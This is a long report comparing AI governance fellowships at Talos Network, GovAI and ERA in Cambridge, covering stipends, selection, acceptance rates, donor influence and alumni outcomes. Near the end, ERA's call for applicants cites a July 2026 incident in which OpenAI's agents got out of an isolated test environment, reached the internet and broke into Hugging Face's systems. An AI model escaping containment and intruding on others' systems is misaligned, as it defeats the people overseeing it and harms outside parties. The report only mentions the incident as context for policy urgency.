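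In 2024 fellows on placement received a modest €2,000 a month, or €12,000 over six months. GovAI's winter 2027 fellowship pays £12,000 for three months. A recent graduate with few commitments can manage on the placement stipend, but for someone like Teixeira, with several years of work behind him, it could mean a significant loss of income.

A placement costs Talos Network more than the 2024 stipend. In late 2024, Talos Network put the cost of an additional placement at $18,000, and a year later it put the cost of a six-month junior placement at €20,000, or about €3,300 a month. It did not break down the second figure for donors, so the difference from the 2024 stipend could be a higher stipend, tax and social insurance, administration, or some of each.

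The legal position of fellows is also unclear. Talos Network advertised the spring 2026 fellowship as a traineeship, and the Centre for Future Generations describes its placements as funded by Talos Network, but neither organisation names the employer. Applicants should ask, because the answer can affect sick pay, social insurance and, for anyone from outside the EU, the right to work.

### The range of hosts

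Talos Network's appeal for 2026 names 13 hosts and mentions others. They fall into rough groups, although several could fit in more than one.

| Type of host | Hosts |
|---|---|
| General policy think tanks | Centre for European Policy Studies, European Policy Centre |
| Think tanks on technology and society | Centre for Future Generations, Interface, Ada Lovelace Institute |
| Groups focused on advanced AI and its risks | Future of Life Institute, The Future Society, Pour Demain, SaferAI, Simon Institute |
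| Digital rights and anti-monopoly groups | Center for Democracy and Technology, Open Markets Institute |
| International organisation | OECD.AI |

The job depends heavily on the host. At a group focused on advanced AI, colleagues already accept that loss of control is worth worrying about and can argue about the details. At a general think tank, AI competes for attention with trade, energy and defence, and a fellow has to explain to unconvinced colleagues why it matters. That may be better preparation for government, where most colleagues won't be AI specialists either.

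At a digital rights or anti-monopoly group, a fellow may spend months on surveillance, discrimination or the market power of large technology companies. These problems are serious, but most applicants to a programme about advanced AI are drawn by other concerns. Talos Network evidently still considers these placements worthwhile, perhaps because groups with different priorities have to form coalitions to change a European law.

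Some of the speakers who addressed Mason-Williams and his cohort came from organisations that take fellows, so the talks also gave fellows and possible hosts some chance to assess each other before a placement.

### What happens when the placement ends

Talos Network has not published how often hosts hire their fellows. Conrad wrote that many placements turn into full-time jobs and that others make fellows stronger candidates elsewhere, but gave no number for either. It would be useful to know how many of the fellows who began a placement had a job with the host six months after it ended, how many had a job elsewhere in AI policy, and how many had neither. Talos Network probably has most of this information, since it pays for the placements and keeps in touch with its alumni.

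There is no clear public evidence of where the CFG fellows Van Damme, Jacqueminet and Tzifa-Kratira went after their placements. Van Damme's staff page gives his title as Foresight Analyst, but this may not mean he has a permanent job. CFG seems to give fellows ordinary staff titles during their placements, since it called Teixeira both an Advanced AI Policy Analyst and a Talos fellow.

The employer changed for the two who joined the Advanced AI team. CFG moved all its advanced AI work into a new, independent foundation, Arq, under Max Reddel, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*. Janků went to Arq. The announcement names only Reddel, so the other two may have moved with the team, stayed at CFG or left. Talos alumni helped to found Arq, which suggests that people from the fellowship can become important in this small circle of organisations.

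Money also limits whether hosts can hire the fellows they like. CFG's income covered €5.58 million of its €7.28 million spending in 2025, and it drew the rest from reserves, as planned. Its priorities for 2026 were to raise more money and stay about the same size. It had spent €3.9 million on staff and contractors, or roughly €110,000 for each full-time post. A junior analyst would cost less than that average, but a host that paid nothing for a fellow would have to find a salary to keep them.

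This makes a low hiring rate hard to interpret. It might mean the fellows were not good enough, or that their hosts never had the money for a permanent post. A high rate would be better news, since the hosts would be choosing to spend their own money on the fellows. Even then, some hosts might have hired someone for the same job without Talos, in which case the free placement would have saved them money without adding anyone to the field.

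### Outside pay and influence

CFG promises policymakers independent analysis. It does not accept governments or companies as its main funders, takes no money from political parties, and started with money from two philanthropic foundations. Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker, has supplied most of Talos Network's budget, so it probably pays indirectly for much of the time of the Talos fellows who write recommendations at CFG and take them to European officials.

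This could distort what think tanks work on, even if the donor never tries to influence their conclusions. CFG can add someone to work on AI for free, but it has to raise a salary to add someone on neurotechnology. If a dozen hosts face the same choice every year, Brussels will get more AI research than the hosts would have paid for themselves. People who share the donor's view of AI will welcome this, but others can reasonably object that a foreign donor is helping to set the European policy agenda without having to persuade anyone in Europe that its priorities are right.

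Disclosure helps only partly. CFG announced that Talos Network was paying for its fellows, and it identifies them as Talos fellows on their staff pages. An official who wants to know the original source of the money must also find out who funds Talos Network. Few people will do this before meeting someone introduced as a policy analyst.

The training is also closely connected to the hosts. Talos Network included CFG's blueprint for a CERN for AI among the sample readings for its spring 2026 course. A fellow could read the proposal as course material in February and be promoting it for CFG in April. Newcomers need to know the proposals under discussion in Brussels, but they would also benefit from reading a good case against this one.

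There are reasonable replies to these worries. Three placements at €20,000 each come to €60,000, about 1.5% of what CFG spent on staff and contractors in 2025, which is unlikely to change its direction. Hosts can interview fellows before taking them, and they decide what work to give them. Some hosts also have quite different priorities from the donor. The Open Markets Institute, for example, wants to break the power of large technology companies whether or not AI turns out to be catastrophic. A think tank that refuses to depend on governments or companies usually has to rely on philanthropy.

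These replies are mostly convincing for think tanks, if the host is large enough to do without the free staff and open about who pays them. A group with four employees that takes two fellows a year is in a weaker position than CFG because it may come to depend on the fellows.

Outside funding is a more difficult issue for placements in government than for those at think tanks, because a fellow in a ministry may see confidential documents and help draft the rules, while officials can ignore a think tank's paper. Talos Network recognises that government institutions may be wary of a single American donor, and says its narrow funding is probably the main obstacle to offering new kinds of placement. GovAI's secondments to governments raise a similar question about who pays.

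Talos Network's answer is to find more donors. The €200,000 it sought for government placements would pay for ten at the junior rate. Having more donors might satisfy an institution whose rules forbid pay from a single foreign source, but not someone who thinks no private donor should pay for ministry staff. Governments could avoid the problem by paying for the expertise themselves. CFG recommends this in its preparedness report, where hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay is one of the six most urgent proposals.

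## GovAI's summer and winter fellowships in London

GovAI is a think tank, and its fellows are based alongside professional researchers who do similar work, whereas Talos Network places its fellows at outside think tanks. GovAI's researchers study how AI companies should manage the risks of their most capable models, how governments might regulate those companies, and how AI is affecting the economy. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and his colleagues have given AI companies feedback on their safety policies.

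### From an Oxford institute to King's Cross

Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at the University of Oxford, founded GovAI in 2018 within the university's Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI says it took over from two earlier research groups, at Oxford and Yale, which is probably why its annual reports date the work from 2016. In 2021 Dafoe had the chance of a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI company. GovAI said at the time that the university had told it he could not hold both jobs, which prompted GovAI to leave Oxford and become a non-profit. It continued to rely on the charity Effective Ventures as its legal and financial sponsor until 2024, when it set up its own American charity with a British subsidiary.

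The fellowship was small until recently. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists 36 fellows in 2024, 50% more than the year before, which implies 24 in 2023. GovAI planned to take just over 60 in 2025 but took 81, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It expected to take around 100 in 2026.

Fellows worked in Oxford until April 2025, when GovAI moved its British office to King's Cross in central London. It hoped to find more talented people there and to be closer to policymakers and other policy groups. GovAI's annual report places both of that year's British cohorts in the new office, but this can't be quite right for the first, which started in January. GovAI had promised those fellows a desk in Oxford from January to April, in an advert reposted by Opportunities for Youth. The cohort that started in July was therefore the first to spend its whole fellowship in London.

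A third cohort began in Washington in October 2025. GovAI's *DC Fellowship 2025/26* describes a programme much like London's, with a supervisor, a research project and two weeks of exploration at the start, but focused on American AI policy. GovAI calls it bipartisan and expects about 20 people in each cohort, compared with 40 to 50 in London. The next Washington cohort runs from 7 June to 27 August 2027, the same dates as the London summer fellowship.

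As it grew, GovAI increased its spending from $6.07 million in 2024 to $11.9 million in 2025. Its backers in 2025 included Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. About 60% of that year's spending went on staff, including fellows, and some of the rest was the one-off cost of fitting out the London office. GovAI doesn't publish a separate cost for the fellowship, but at the current London rate, paying 100 fellows would cost £1.2 million a year, excluding supervision and office space.

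### How the twelve weeks work

After the first two weeks of exploration, fellows on the main Research Track have ten weeks to carry out their chosen project. GovAI asks its staff and contacts for project ideas before each cohort starts, so fellows without a strong idea of their own can take up someone else's.

As in the Cambridge fellowship, each fellow has a research manager and a supervisor, who is a subject expert from GovAI or elsewhere. The research manager is responsible for 10 to 15 fellows and meets each of them weekly to set goals, keep the project on schedule and discuss what job the fellow might do next, according to GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*. Fellows also meet their supervisors weekly, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*. Two regular meetings a week is probably more attention than most junior think tank employees get.

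The rest of the timetable is meant to fill gaps in fellows' knowledge and professional networks. It includes weekly seminars on AI governance, question-and-answer sessions with outside experts, skills workshops, and meetings where fellows share work in progress. GovAI also holds other events at the office. On 31 July 2025, while the summer cohort was there, it held a seminar on whether AI could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, where its researchers presented their forecasts and proposed standards for testing models.

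Ten weeks is enough time to write a careful policy report but tight for a journal article. Peer review alone can take longer than that, so a fellow who writes an article may have only an unpublished draft when applying for jobs.

One recent winter fellow had worked at the British Foreign Office and, before that, built neural networks for brain-computer interfaces at a NASA research centre. At GovAI he studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI, which would change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did. The topic suits a diplomat's experience, and Western policymakers who worry about a race with China would benefit from knowing how Chinese readers interpret such essays. Even with his background, he next took another temporary position, as a 2026 fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, according to IAPS's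 *2026 AI Policy Fellows*.

The fellows' collective output is harder to judge. GovAI posts summaries of the topics each cohort worked on, but the publication list in its 2025 report does not mark which authors were fellows. Many of the listed papers have several authors, some from other institutions.

Fellows also benefit from GovAI's network. GovAI keeps databases of people it has come across and recommends candidates when other organisations ask for names. In its first full alumni survey, in 2024, it found that the contacts people made at GovAI had contributed a great deal to their later careers, and it planned more alumni events in response. The average respondent thought the fellowship had brought their career forward by a year and raised their future impact in the field by 50%. In the latest survey, the estimate for impact was around 40%. These figures are guesses about how respondents'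 careers would have gone without the fellowship, and GovAI has not said how many alumni replied. Their emphasis on the network is more telling, since a newcomer could in principle do the reading and writing at home.

### Pay and visas

Winter 2027 fellows will be in London from 18 January to 9 April, full-time and in person. GovAI pays a £12,000 salary, contributes to travel costs to London and provides lunch on weekdays. It lists no help with housing, and housing in central London is likely to take a large part of the salary. The pay is a third higher than the £9,000 offered for the winter 2025 fellowship, when the office was still in Oxford.

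The fellowship pays £12,000 for twelve weeks, equivalent to £52,000 a year. That is a decent rate for a recent graduate, but a mid-career lawyer or civil servant may lose money by accepting and has to leave or pause a permanent job. GovAI sometimes makes special arrangements for senior candidates with exceptional records.

GovAI can sponsor three-month work visas, so people from outside the UK can take part on the same terms. They have to stay in the country where they apply while the authorities process the visa, which is awkward for anyone who needs to travel in the autumn. The visa covers only the fellowship, so a foreign fellow who wants to stay in London afterwards needs an employer that can sponsor a longer one, and a small policy group may never have done so.

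### Selection

The winter 2027 round took applications until 12 July 2026, six months before the fellowship was due to start. There were three rounds, the first in two parts:

1. A written application, followed for selected candidates by an automated test of abstract reasoning that takes about 20 minutes.
2. A remote work test in August, for which GovAI paid candidates.
3. A remote interview and reference checks in September, with final decisions in October.

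For the Research Track, GovAI looks for clear, insightful and even-handed writing, relevant knowledge, and good judgement about which research questions are feasible and worth pursuing. It also wants people who take criticism well, are comfortable admitting uncertainty and seriously intend to work in AI governance. GovAI has no strict degree requirement, but it expects the strongest candidates to have done graduate study or research, or to have worked in policy or a closely related area.

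The automated reasoning test is fairly new. The advert for winter 2025 listed only a written submission, a work test and an interview, but GovAI had added the reasoning test by the summer 2026 round, probably because of the number of applications. Spending five minutes on each of the 18,000 applications it received in 2025 would take one person about 40 working weeks. Work tests take longer to mark, and GovAI pays for each one, so it has a strong reason to narrow the field with an automated test first. This disadvantages good writers who do badly on timed puzzles, because GovAI may never see any of their policy work beyond the application form.

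Paying candidates for the work test is good practice. Those with full-time jobs or children give up something to do it, and with this much competition nearly everyone who takes it will be rejected.

### An acceptance rate of about half a percent

GovAI puts its acceptance rate at 0.5%, based on nearly 20,000 applications a year for around 100 places. Readers can roughly check this figure against its annual reports.

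| Year | Applications | Fellows | Fellows divided by applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 670 | 24 | 3.6% |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 0.37% |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | 0.45% |

The 2025 report contains two totals for fellows. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's executive director, writes in his introduction that 74 people took part, which would lower the rate to 0.41%. The chapter on training lists 81, described there as a 125% increase on the previous year, which matches a rise from 36. Garfinkel was counting people in the "full-time" programme, so the other seven may have been senior fellows on special terms, but GovAI doesn't explain the difference.

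A larger problem is that the fellows in each row were not all chosen from the applications in that row. GovAI recruits many months ahead. Fellows who started in January 2025 had applied by August 2024, and those who started in June 2026 had applied in time for a work test in January 2026. Many of the 18,000 applications from 2025 were therefore probably for places in 2026. Dividing the 100 places planned for 2026 by those 18,000 applications gives 0.56%. Dividing the 81 fellows of 2025 by the 9,700 applications of 2024 gives 0.84%, but this is probably too high, because at least some of the fellows who went to Washington in October 2025 likely applied that year.

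The totals also include Washington, and GovAI gives no separate figures for London. It is also unclear how many people applied. GovAI described the 9,700 as applicants in one report and as applications in the next, and someone who applied for both summer and winter may be counted twice. Correcting for these problems would not bring the rate above 1%.

In 2023, by contrast, about one application in 28 succeeded. The number of fellows has more than tripled since then, but applications rose 14-fold in a single year and then nearly doubled again. GovAI noticed more mid- and late-career applicants moving from neighbouring fields. Recent fellows have included senior government officials, established academics, lawyers, software engineers and a bestselling author. GovAI says it tries to admit a good proportion of people early in their careers, but it doesn't publish the figure. A 23-year-old with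 a new master's degree may therefore join fellows with much more experience.

### The Applied Track

GovAI opened the Applied Track in summer 2026 because policy groups were increasingly asking for operations and communications staff, managers of research and other programmes, and people who could deal with policymakers. A fellowship built around a research paper does little for someone who wants one of those jobs, and may put them off applying. The shortage seems real, since the employers who spoke to 80,000 Hours in 2025 also struggled to find chiefs of staff.

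The track is for event organisers, fundraisers and others who have done this sort of work in another field, and for researchers who want to change jobs. Past projects have included a brand and outreach strategy for an AI safety organisation, a series of events, and software to automate an organisation's routine work. An experienced communications officer learns little about communications from such a project, but spends three months among people who talk about AI governance all day and leaves with something to show a future employer in the field.

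GovAI seems to have changed who chooses the fellows' projects. According to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, fellows would work on projects of their choice and had to explain how the project would help them into a non-research career. For winter 2027, GovAI and its partners propose the projects. Partners had already proposed some of the summer ones, so the first cohort may have had both options. The newer arrangement is worse for fellows with unusual ideas of their own, but it is probably better for getting a job, because a partner that proposes a project presumably wants the result and sees the fellow's work.

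The list of partners has since grown to include Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, both of which fund GovAI. Fellows can properly do projects for grantmakers, and grantmakers in this field are short of staff. But GovAI would find it harder to turn down a weak proposal from one of its funders than from anyone else.

By the summer 2027 round, GovAI had also separated the two tracks more clearly. It now directs people to the Research Track if they want to do policy research or explain research to policymakers, because GovAI's researchers handle their own contacts with government.

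Applied candidates go through the same rounds as researchers, including the abstract reasoning test. That test seems more relevant for someone who will analyse regulation than for someone who will run conferences. The first Applied fellows finished on 28 August 2026, so it's too early to know whether the track leads to the jobs it was designed for.

### Research Scholars and secondments

GovAI's other main route into the field is Research Scholar, a one-year post that is closer to a normal job than the fellowship. Scholars in London typically earn between £75,000 and £95,000 a year, according to GovAI's *Research Scholar*, and those in Washington $100,000 to $150,000. They have a supervisor, a separate mentor and a research manager, and considerable freedom to choose what they work on. GovAI cannot renew the contract after twelve months, but scholars can apply for a longer post there.

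Selection involves a written application, a reasoning test, at least one paid work test, two interviews and reference checks. GovAI hosted 14 scholars in 2024 and 15 in 2025, and aimed for 18 to 20 in 2026. It has expanded this programme much more slowly than the fellowship, which is unsurprising because each place costs several times as much.

A year gives scholars time for larger projects. Amelia Michael, who became a scholar in 2025, compared the cost of building and running a large data centre in the United States and in the United Arab Emirates. Michael estimated that the total costs were about the same, with cheaper energy in the United States offsetting higher building costs. If so, American companies' growing interest in building in the Emirates must have other causes, such as subsidies, business opportunities or a wish to protect themselves against delays at home. The estimate is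 provisional because no one had yet built a data centre of that size in the Emirates, but officials deciding on export policy need this kind of factual research.

Some scholars do hardly any research. One group of past scholars went on secondment to help governments, and others started organisations. Alumni of GovAI's programmes founded Trajectory Labs, which builds safety tests for AI companies, and the Safe AI Forum, which arranges international talks on AI safety. The Safe AI Forum has since proposed projects for Applied Track fellows.

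In a secondment, a GovAI scholar or other staff member works temporarily for a public body, full-time or part-time, while remaining attached to GovAI. Hosts have included the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for AI policy, and the OECD, where two people worked with the Strategic Foresight Unit. In 2024 GovAI staff also spent time at the AI Security Institute. GovAI reported more secondments in both 2024 and 2025, but gave no total for either year.

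For a scholar, this is the closest thing GovAI offers to a Talos placement. It is better in one respect, because someone working in the department can see why officials ignore a recommendation, which a think tank researcher can spend years guessing at. The public body gets specialist help that it might struggle to hire at civil service pay.

GovAI has not published who pays secondees or what rules they follow. The rules matter because GovAI also advises AI companies on their safety policies, and the department's own institute tests those companies' models. A secondee could learn something in government that would help a colleague advising a company. The department may well have strict confidentiality terms to prevent this, as it would for any outside expert, but seeing them would be reassuring.

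Scholars who left in 2024 went to the EU AI Office, the British think tank Demos and Google DeepMind, among other places. Those who left in 2025 went to the AI Security Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Microsoft. GovAI kept three former scholars as Research Fellows, its longer-term research staff, and one, John Halstead, now leads its team on threats from AI. Many scholars were well qualified when they arrived. One, whom ERA's *Alumni outcomes* calls Claire, had completed the Cambridge fellowship and worked with the United Nations and the US government before she came to GovAI. She now works on AI governance at Microsoft.

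### Where fellows are a year later

About 60% of those who complete the three-month fellowship have a longer-term role in AI governance a year later. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields. GovAI counts AI safety work outside governance, such as technical safety research, among the other fields, so the share working on AI risk in some form must be higher than 60%.

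This figure is more informative than Talos Network's 70% because GovAI counts people at a fixed date and excludes temporary posts. But GovAI doesn't give a denominator or define "longer-term". Without a definition, it is unclear whether the Research Scholar post counts, since it is a well-paid job in AI governance but lasts exactly a year.

The figure also describes an earlier and smaller programme. GovAI published it at the start of 2026, when nobody from the 2025 cohorts had been out for a year, so it can only cover people who finished by early 2025. GovAI took only 60 fellows in 2023 and 2024 combined. The 81 fellows of 2025 entered the job market in much larger cohorts, and around 100 more were due to follow in 2026. The share may hold if policy groups and governments have been hiring fast enough, but otherwise it will fall even if the fellows are just as good.

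GovAI is now better placed to find out, because during 2025 it built its first full database of what alumni did after the programme. It plans to use the database to improve its selection and career advice. It will soon be a year since the last of the 2025 fellows, in Washington, finished the programme.

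## The Cambridge existential risk fellowships: from CERI to ERA:AI

Nandini Shiralkar, a student at Trinity College, Cambridge, founded the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) and started its summer research fellowship during the pandemic, according to the college's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023).

### A student project becomes a separate organisation

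The 2022 fellowship lasted ten weeks, and CERI expected about ten of its fellows to work on AI safety. CERI's team had grown from six people to twelve by then, according to Shiralkar. Researchers at the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) mentored some of the fellows. According to CSER's *CERI Fellows 2022* (2022), two of these fellows, Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney, studied how to screen orders for custom-made DNA, which someone could use to recreate a virus such as smallpox.

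By the end of that year, students ran some of CERI's projects alone, while full-time staff helped run others. CERI decided to separate the two kinds of project. The student group kept the local events, and the fellowship went to ERA. The name changed partly because people confused CERI with CHERI, SERI, BERI and LERI. One reader of ERA's announcement thought it unwise to give up the prestige of the word Cambridge. Shiralkar replied that ERA might one day want to run a programme elsewhere. The fellowship is still in Cambridge and still has the city in its title.

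ERA's first fellowship, in 2023, lasted eight weeks and offered 34 talks and discussions on topics from AI alignment to nuclear negotiations. Speakers included members and critics of the effective altruism movement, and staff told fellows that ERA had no official line on most questions. ERA reported that in its feedback survey, fellows gave an average of 8.4 out of 10 for the knowledge they had gained but only 7.1 for research skills. It admitted that its attempts to teach research methods had been rather unsuccessful, partly because a project on the theory of AI agents and a project on treaties need very different methods.

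### The 2023 selection round

ERA described its 2023 selection in more detail than the other programmes have described theirs. In 22 days it received 631 applications from 556 people, some of whom applied under more than one subject.

| Subject | Applications |
|---|---|
| AI governance | 167 |
| Technical AI safety | 127 |
| Climate change | 100 |
| Biosecurity | 96 |
| Miscellaneous and general | 86 |
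| Nuclear risk | 51 |

Nearly half the applications were for AI, a year before ERA dropped its other subjects. The counts by subject add up to 627, four fewer than ERA's total.

Applicants sent a CV, which counted for little, and answered open questions. Everyone answered the same questions on motivation, reasoning and experience, along with others that tested knowledge of their chosen subject. ERA then invited 80 people to an interview of about half an hour with the research manager for their subject, who asked each of them the same prepared questions.

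Within each subject, ERA ranked candidates roughly by a weighted average, with the application counting for five parts and the interview for three. A candidate who scored 6 out of 10 on the application and 9 in the interview would average about 7.1, slightly ahead of one who scored 8 and 5, who would average about 6.9. ERA gave the application more weight because it was far longer than the interview. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't show which of the two better predicts who will do good research.

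Application and interview scores agreed to some extent, but the interviews changed the ranking of candidates a lot. ERA saw this as a reason to keep them, because if the two scores had matched closely, it could have chosen fellows on applications alone. However, everyone interviewed had already done well on the application, so the remaining differences in their application scores were unlikely to predict much. Luck in a half-hour interview can also change the ranking. To find out whether the interviews added information or just noise, ERA would have to compare both scores with the quality of fellows' later research, and it does not appear to have published such a comparison.

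ERA had expected to take about 20 fellows, three or four in each subject. It took 31 because it thought the applications were good enough, and offered remote places because it could not host them all. Trinity College reported that all 31 came to Cambridge, but ERA wrote elsewhere of bringing 24 researchers together, so about seven probably worked remotely at least part of the time. The 31 made up 39% of those interviewed, 4.9% of applications and 5.6% of applicants. In 2022 CERI received more than 650 applications for about 24 places, an acceptance rate of under 4%. The rate was slightly higher in 2023, mainly because there were more places.

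Scores could not be compared across subjects, so staff decided how many places each subject got by judging the general quality of its applications. This was probably the least reliable step. A climate researcher could lose a place because staff thought less of the climate applicants as a group, and this would not be visible in any formula.

The final cohort had 16 men, 13 women and two people who were non-binary or did not specify. Ten were from the United States and nine from the UK, with no more than two from any other country. Applicants had most often heard about the fellowship through personal contacts and the effective altruism community. ERA accepted people from each source at about the same rate, so it doesn't seem to have favoured insiders when choosing fellows, but its publicity had reached a lot of them.

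ERA acknowledged several mistakes in its application process. It asked people to spend no more than two hours on the form, but fellows reported taking nearly seven on average. It did not make clear how much experience it wanted, and turned away some people it considered over-qualified and others who were under 18 and legally difficult to hire. Staff marked each application as a whole, so a marker who liked the first answer might be generous to the next. ERA thought it would be fairer for one person to mark everyone's answers to a single question. It also included so many helpful links in its rejection emails that some went to spam, and those applicants thought ERA had ignored them.

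ERA did not ask applicants what they would do that summer if it rejected them, because they would have had a reason to make their alternatives sound worse. But it recognised that a place probably does more for someone with no other good option. The strongest applicants tend to have the most options, so choosing them may not change the most careers.

For winter 2027, applicants write short essays, which should take about two hours, and ERA invites roughly the top 20% to a first interview. The most promising then have a shorter second interview while ERA contacts their referees. This is close to the second stage that ERA considered adding after 2023. It is less clear whether ERA has made the other change, marking applications one question at a time. ERA noted in 2023 that this would mean waiting until the deadline, but it still reviews applications as they arrive. It plans to take 30 to 35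 fellows, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, but does not appear to have published the number of applications, so the current acceptance rate can't be compared with 2023.

### Why ERA narrowed to AI

In its call for applicants, ERA (2024) explained the change in a sentence about directing its resources towards "an increasingly capable emerging technology". Moritz von Knebel, who had managed the AI governance fellows, replied that the description had also fit AI in 2023 and asked what had changed.

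ERA's fuller answer relied on Cambridge's AI research centres and the careers of ERA's alumni. Its evidence on careers was that four of the six alumni whose stories it had highlighted were still working on AI safety. But ERA had picked the six itself, and when it published six such stories after the 2023 fellowship, it warned readers not to treat them as a representative sample.

The location argument can also support the opposite conclusion. Von Knebel pointed out that CSER, which studies existential risks of every kind, was just as close. Gideon Futerman, who had managed the climate fellows, thought Cambridge's advantage over London was the chance to mix people from different fields.

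Futerman also reported that 75% of the 2022 fellows in one unnamed subject other than AI now had jobs or PhD offers on projects to reduce existential risk from AI. This figure cast doubt on the comparison between alumni. Futerman thought that year's AI fellows had done about equally well. If so, ERA could produce AI researchers without restricting itself to AI. Delaney, for example, worked on DNA screening in 2022, and ERA now lists him at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

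This evidence is thin. The 2022 cohort had only about 24 fellows, spread over several subjects, so 75% might mean three people out of four. It can also support ERA's decision. If most people who come to study another risk leave to work on AI, the fellowship does little for the field they came from, and they might as well start on AI and gain a few months.

Futerman also argued that many AI fellows might have found similar jobs without ERA, as a few rejected applicants apparently had. Fellows in some other subjects came from backgrounds further from existential risk, so the fellowship could change their plans more, though it was less certain to do so. Even so, Futerman thought the larger number of junior jobs in AI made the change slightly better on balance, but was not at all sure.

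ERA's trouble teaching research methods in 2023 may be a better practical reason for narrowing the programme. ERA blamed this partly on the variety of fellows' projects. A narrower programme can teach methods that more of its fellows will use, although AI governance and technical AI safety still share few methods.

ERA did not mention money in its answer, but its main funder had already paid for the narrower programme. Open Philanthropy's grant in January 2023 was for research on existential risks in general. The next, in January 2024, was for a fellowship on risks from advanced AI, according to Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance*. Applications for the fellowship were open until 5 April. The grant records don't show whether ERA proposed the change or the funder wanted it. Either way, ERA would have had to find another donor to keep the other subjects.

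Biological risk has partly returned as a fellowship subject. In autumn 2025, ERA and the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub advertised a separate eight-week fellowship on biological risks that advances in AI make worse, according to ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship*. ERA planned to run it in summer 2026 alongside the main fellowship and at least two large conferences. Climate change and nuclear war have no comparable programme.

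### Grants from Open Philanthropy

The funder's published grants show how much the programme has grown.

| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | CERI's summer programme | $509,543 |
| January 2023 | ERA's first fellowship | £661,720 |
| January 2024 | The first fellowship on AI alone | £809,000 |
| For 2025 | Two AI fellowships and a conference | £1,876,458 |

The list may be incomplete. Open Philanthropy's page for the latest grant mentions earlier support in April 2024, which could be another grant or a different date for the January one. The dollar figures for the 2024 amount also differ. Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risk Alliance Cambridge AI Fellowship* converts the £809,000 to about $833,000, while Good Ventures gives about $1,015,000, which is much closer to the exchange rate at the time.

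If the 2023 grant covered the whole fellowship, it came to about £21,000 for each of the 31 fellows. That is more than Talos Network's €20,000 for a six-month placement, though the ERA grant presumably also covered staff, events and housing in Cambridge as well as fellows' pay. A supervised project at a programme's own office is expensive for its length because no host organisation provides the desk and supervision.

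### The fellowship in winter 2027

The next cohort will be in Cambridge from 18 January to 26 March 2027. ERA extended its fellowship from eight weeks in winter 2026 to ten that summer, the same length as CERI's in 2022.

The £10,000 stipend works out at £1,000 a week, the same rate as at GovAI. In 2024 ERA paid at a rate of £34,125 a year, or £5,250 for eight weeks. Part of the increase may make up for housing, since ERA offered free accommodation in 2023. ERA still says on its home page that it covers lodging, but in its FAQ it tells fellows to find and pay for their own. The FAQ is more detailed and more likely to be right. ERA pays for visas, travel to and from Cambridge, and meals during working hours.

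ERA expects to have 8 to 12 fellows in each of its three streams. Each fellow has a weekly one-hour call with a mentor from outside ERA, who also advises them on where to publish. The research manager chooses the mentor. Fellows can suggest someone, but ERA doesn't guarantee that person. In 2023, ERA had seven research managers for 31 fellows, or four to five fellows each. At GovAI, each research manager now has 10 to 15.

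Every fellow has to present their work at a symposium and submit a written piece, which can be a policy brief, a working paper, a technical report or a plan for a new organisation. According to ERA's *Our Fellows*, governance fellows in 2024 studied whether AI chips could have a built-in self-destruct mechanism, how websites that host open-source models could make them safer, and whether American courts should be able to award larger punitive damages for harm from advanced AI. In a paper listed by ERA, two others, Edward Kembery and Tom Reed, argued that AI companies' safety policies should include a procedure for deciding who gets access to a model.

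Many of the policy organisations that might hire these fellows are in London, about an hour from Cambridge by train. Some of ERA's mentors come from there, including from GovAI and the AI Security Institute. In summer 2026 a mathematics undergraduate from Oxford worked with two of the institute's researchers on tests for misbehaviour in AI models already in use, according to ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*. ERA has also held a policy event at the House of Lords, a networking event with a centre at RAND, and a two-day conference in London on technical AI governance. Fellows make useful contacts at these events, but someone at GovAI's office in King's Cross can meet the same people more easily because they already work in London.

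ERA now looks for a wider range of people than CERI did. Most CERI fellows in 2022 were undergraduates, and in 2024 ERA still thought the programme best suited students and people early in their careers. Today it invites researchers at any career stage, along with lawyers, economists, security specialists and other professionals. Formal research experience helps but is not essential, and undergraduates can still get in.

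The change fits ERA's view, stated in its latest call for applicants, that the next two to three years could be critical. The call cited an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. If ERA is right about the timing, an experienced lawyer or engineer who can contribute within months is a better choice than a first-year student, but otherwise it may be turning away students who could have contributed for forty years.

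ERA offers its best fellows full-time, funded positions of six months or more as Research Scholars, a title GovAI also uses for its own one-year posts. The extra time could help a lot, because fellows often discover only near the end of the ten weeks that their original question was the wrong one. ERA does not say how many fellows get these positions or what they pay. Its FAQ mentions only "short-term extensions" in select cases, so applicants cannot count on more than ten weeks.

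### A governance project: what the UN could do about AI

Claire Dennis spent her eight-week fellowship in 2023 studying the role the United Nations could play in governing AI. Her mentor, Carlos Gutierrez, worked with the Future of Life Institute and the OECD. She and Jason Hausenloy of the United Nations University wrote a working paper, *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023), which the university's Centre for Policy Research published that September, soon after the fellowship ended. They addressed their advice to a new advisory body on AI that the UN Secretary-General had announced.

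They first argue that the UN should focus on foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. Nobody fully understands how these models reach their answers, and new abilities can appear after release. For example, outside researchers adapted Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make music. Testers can find dangerous abilities in a model but can't prove that it has none. Once a developer has released a model, people can copy it cheaply across borders.

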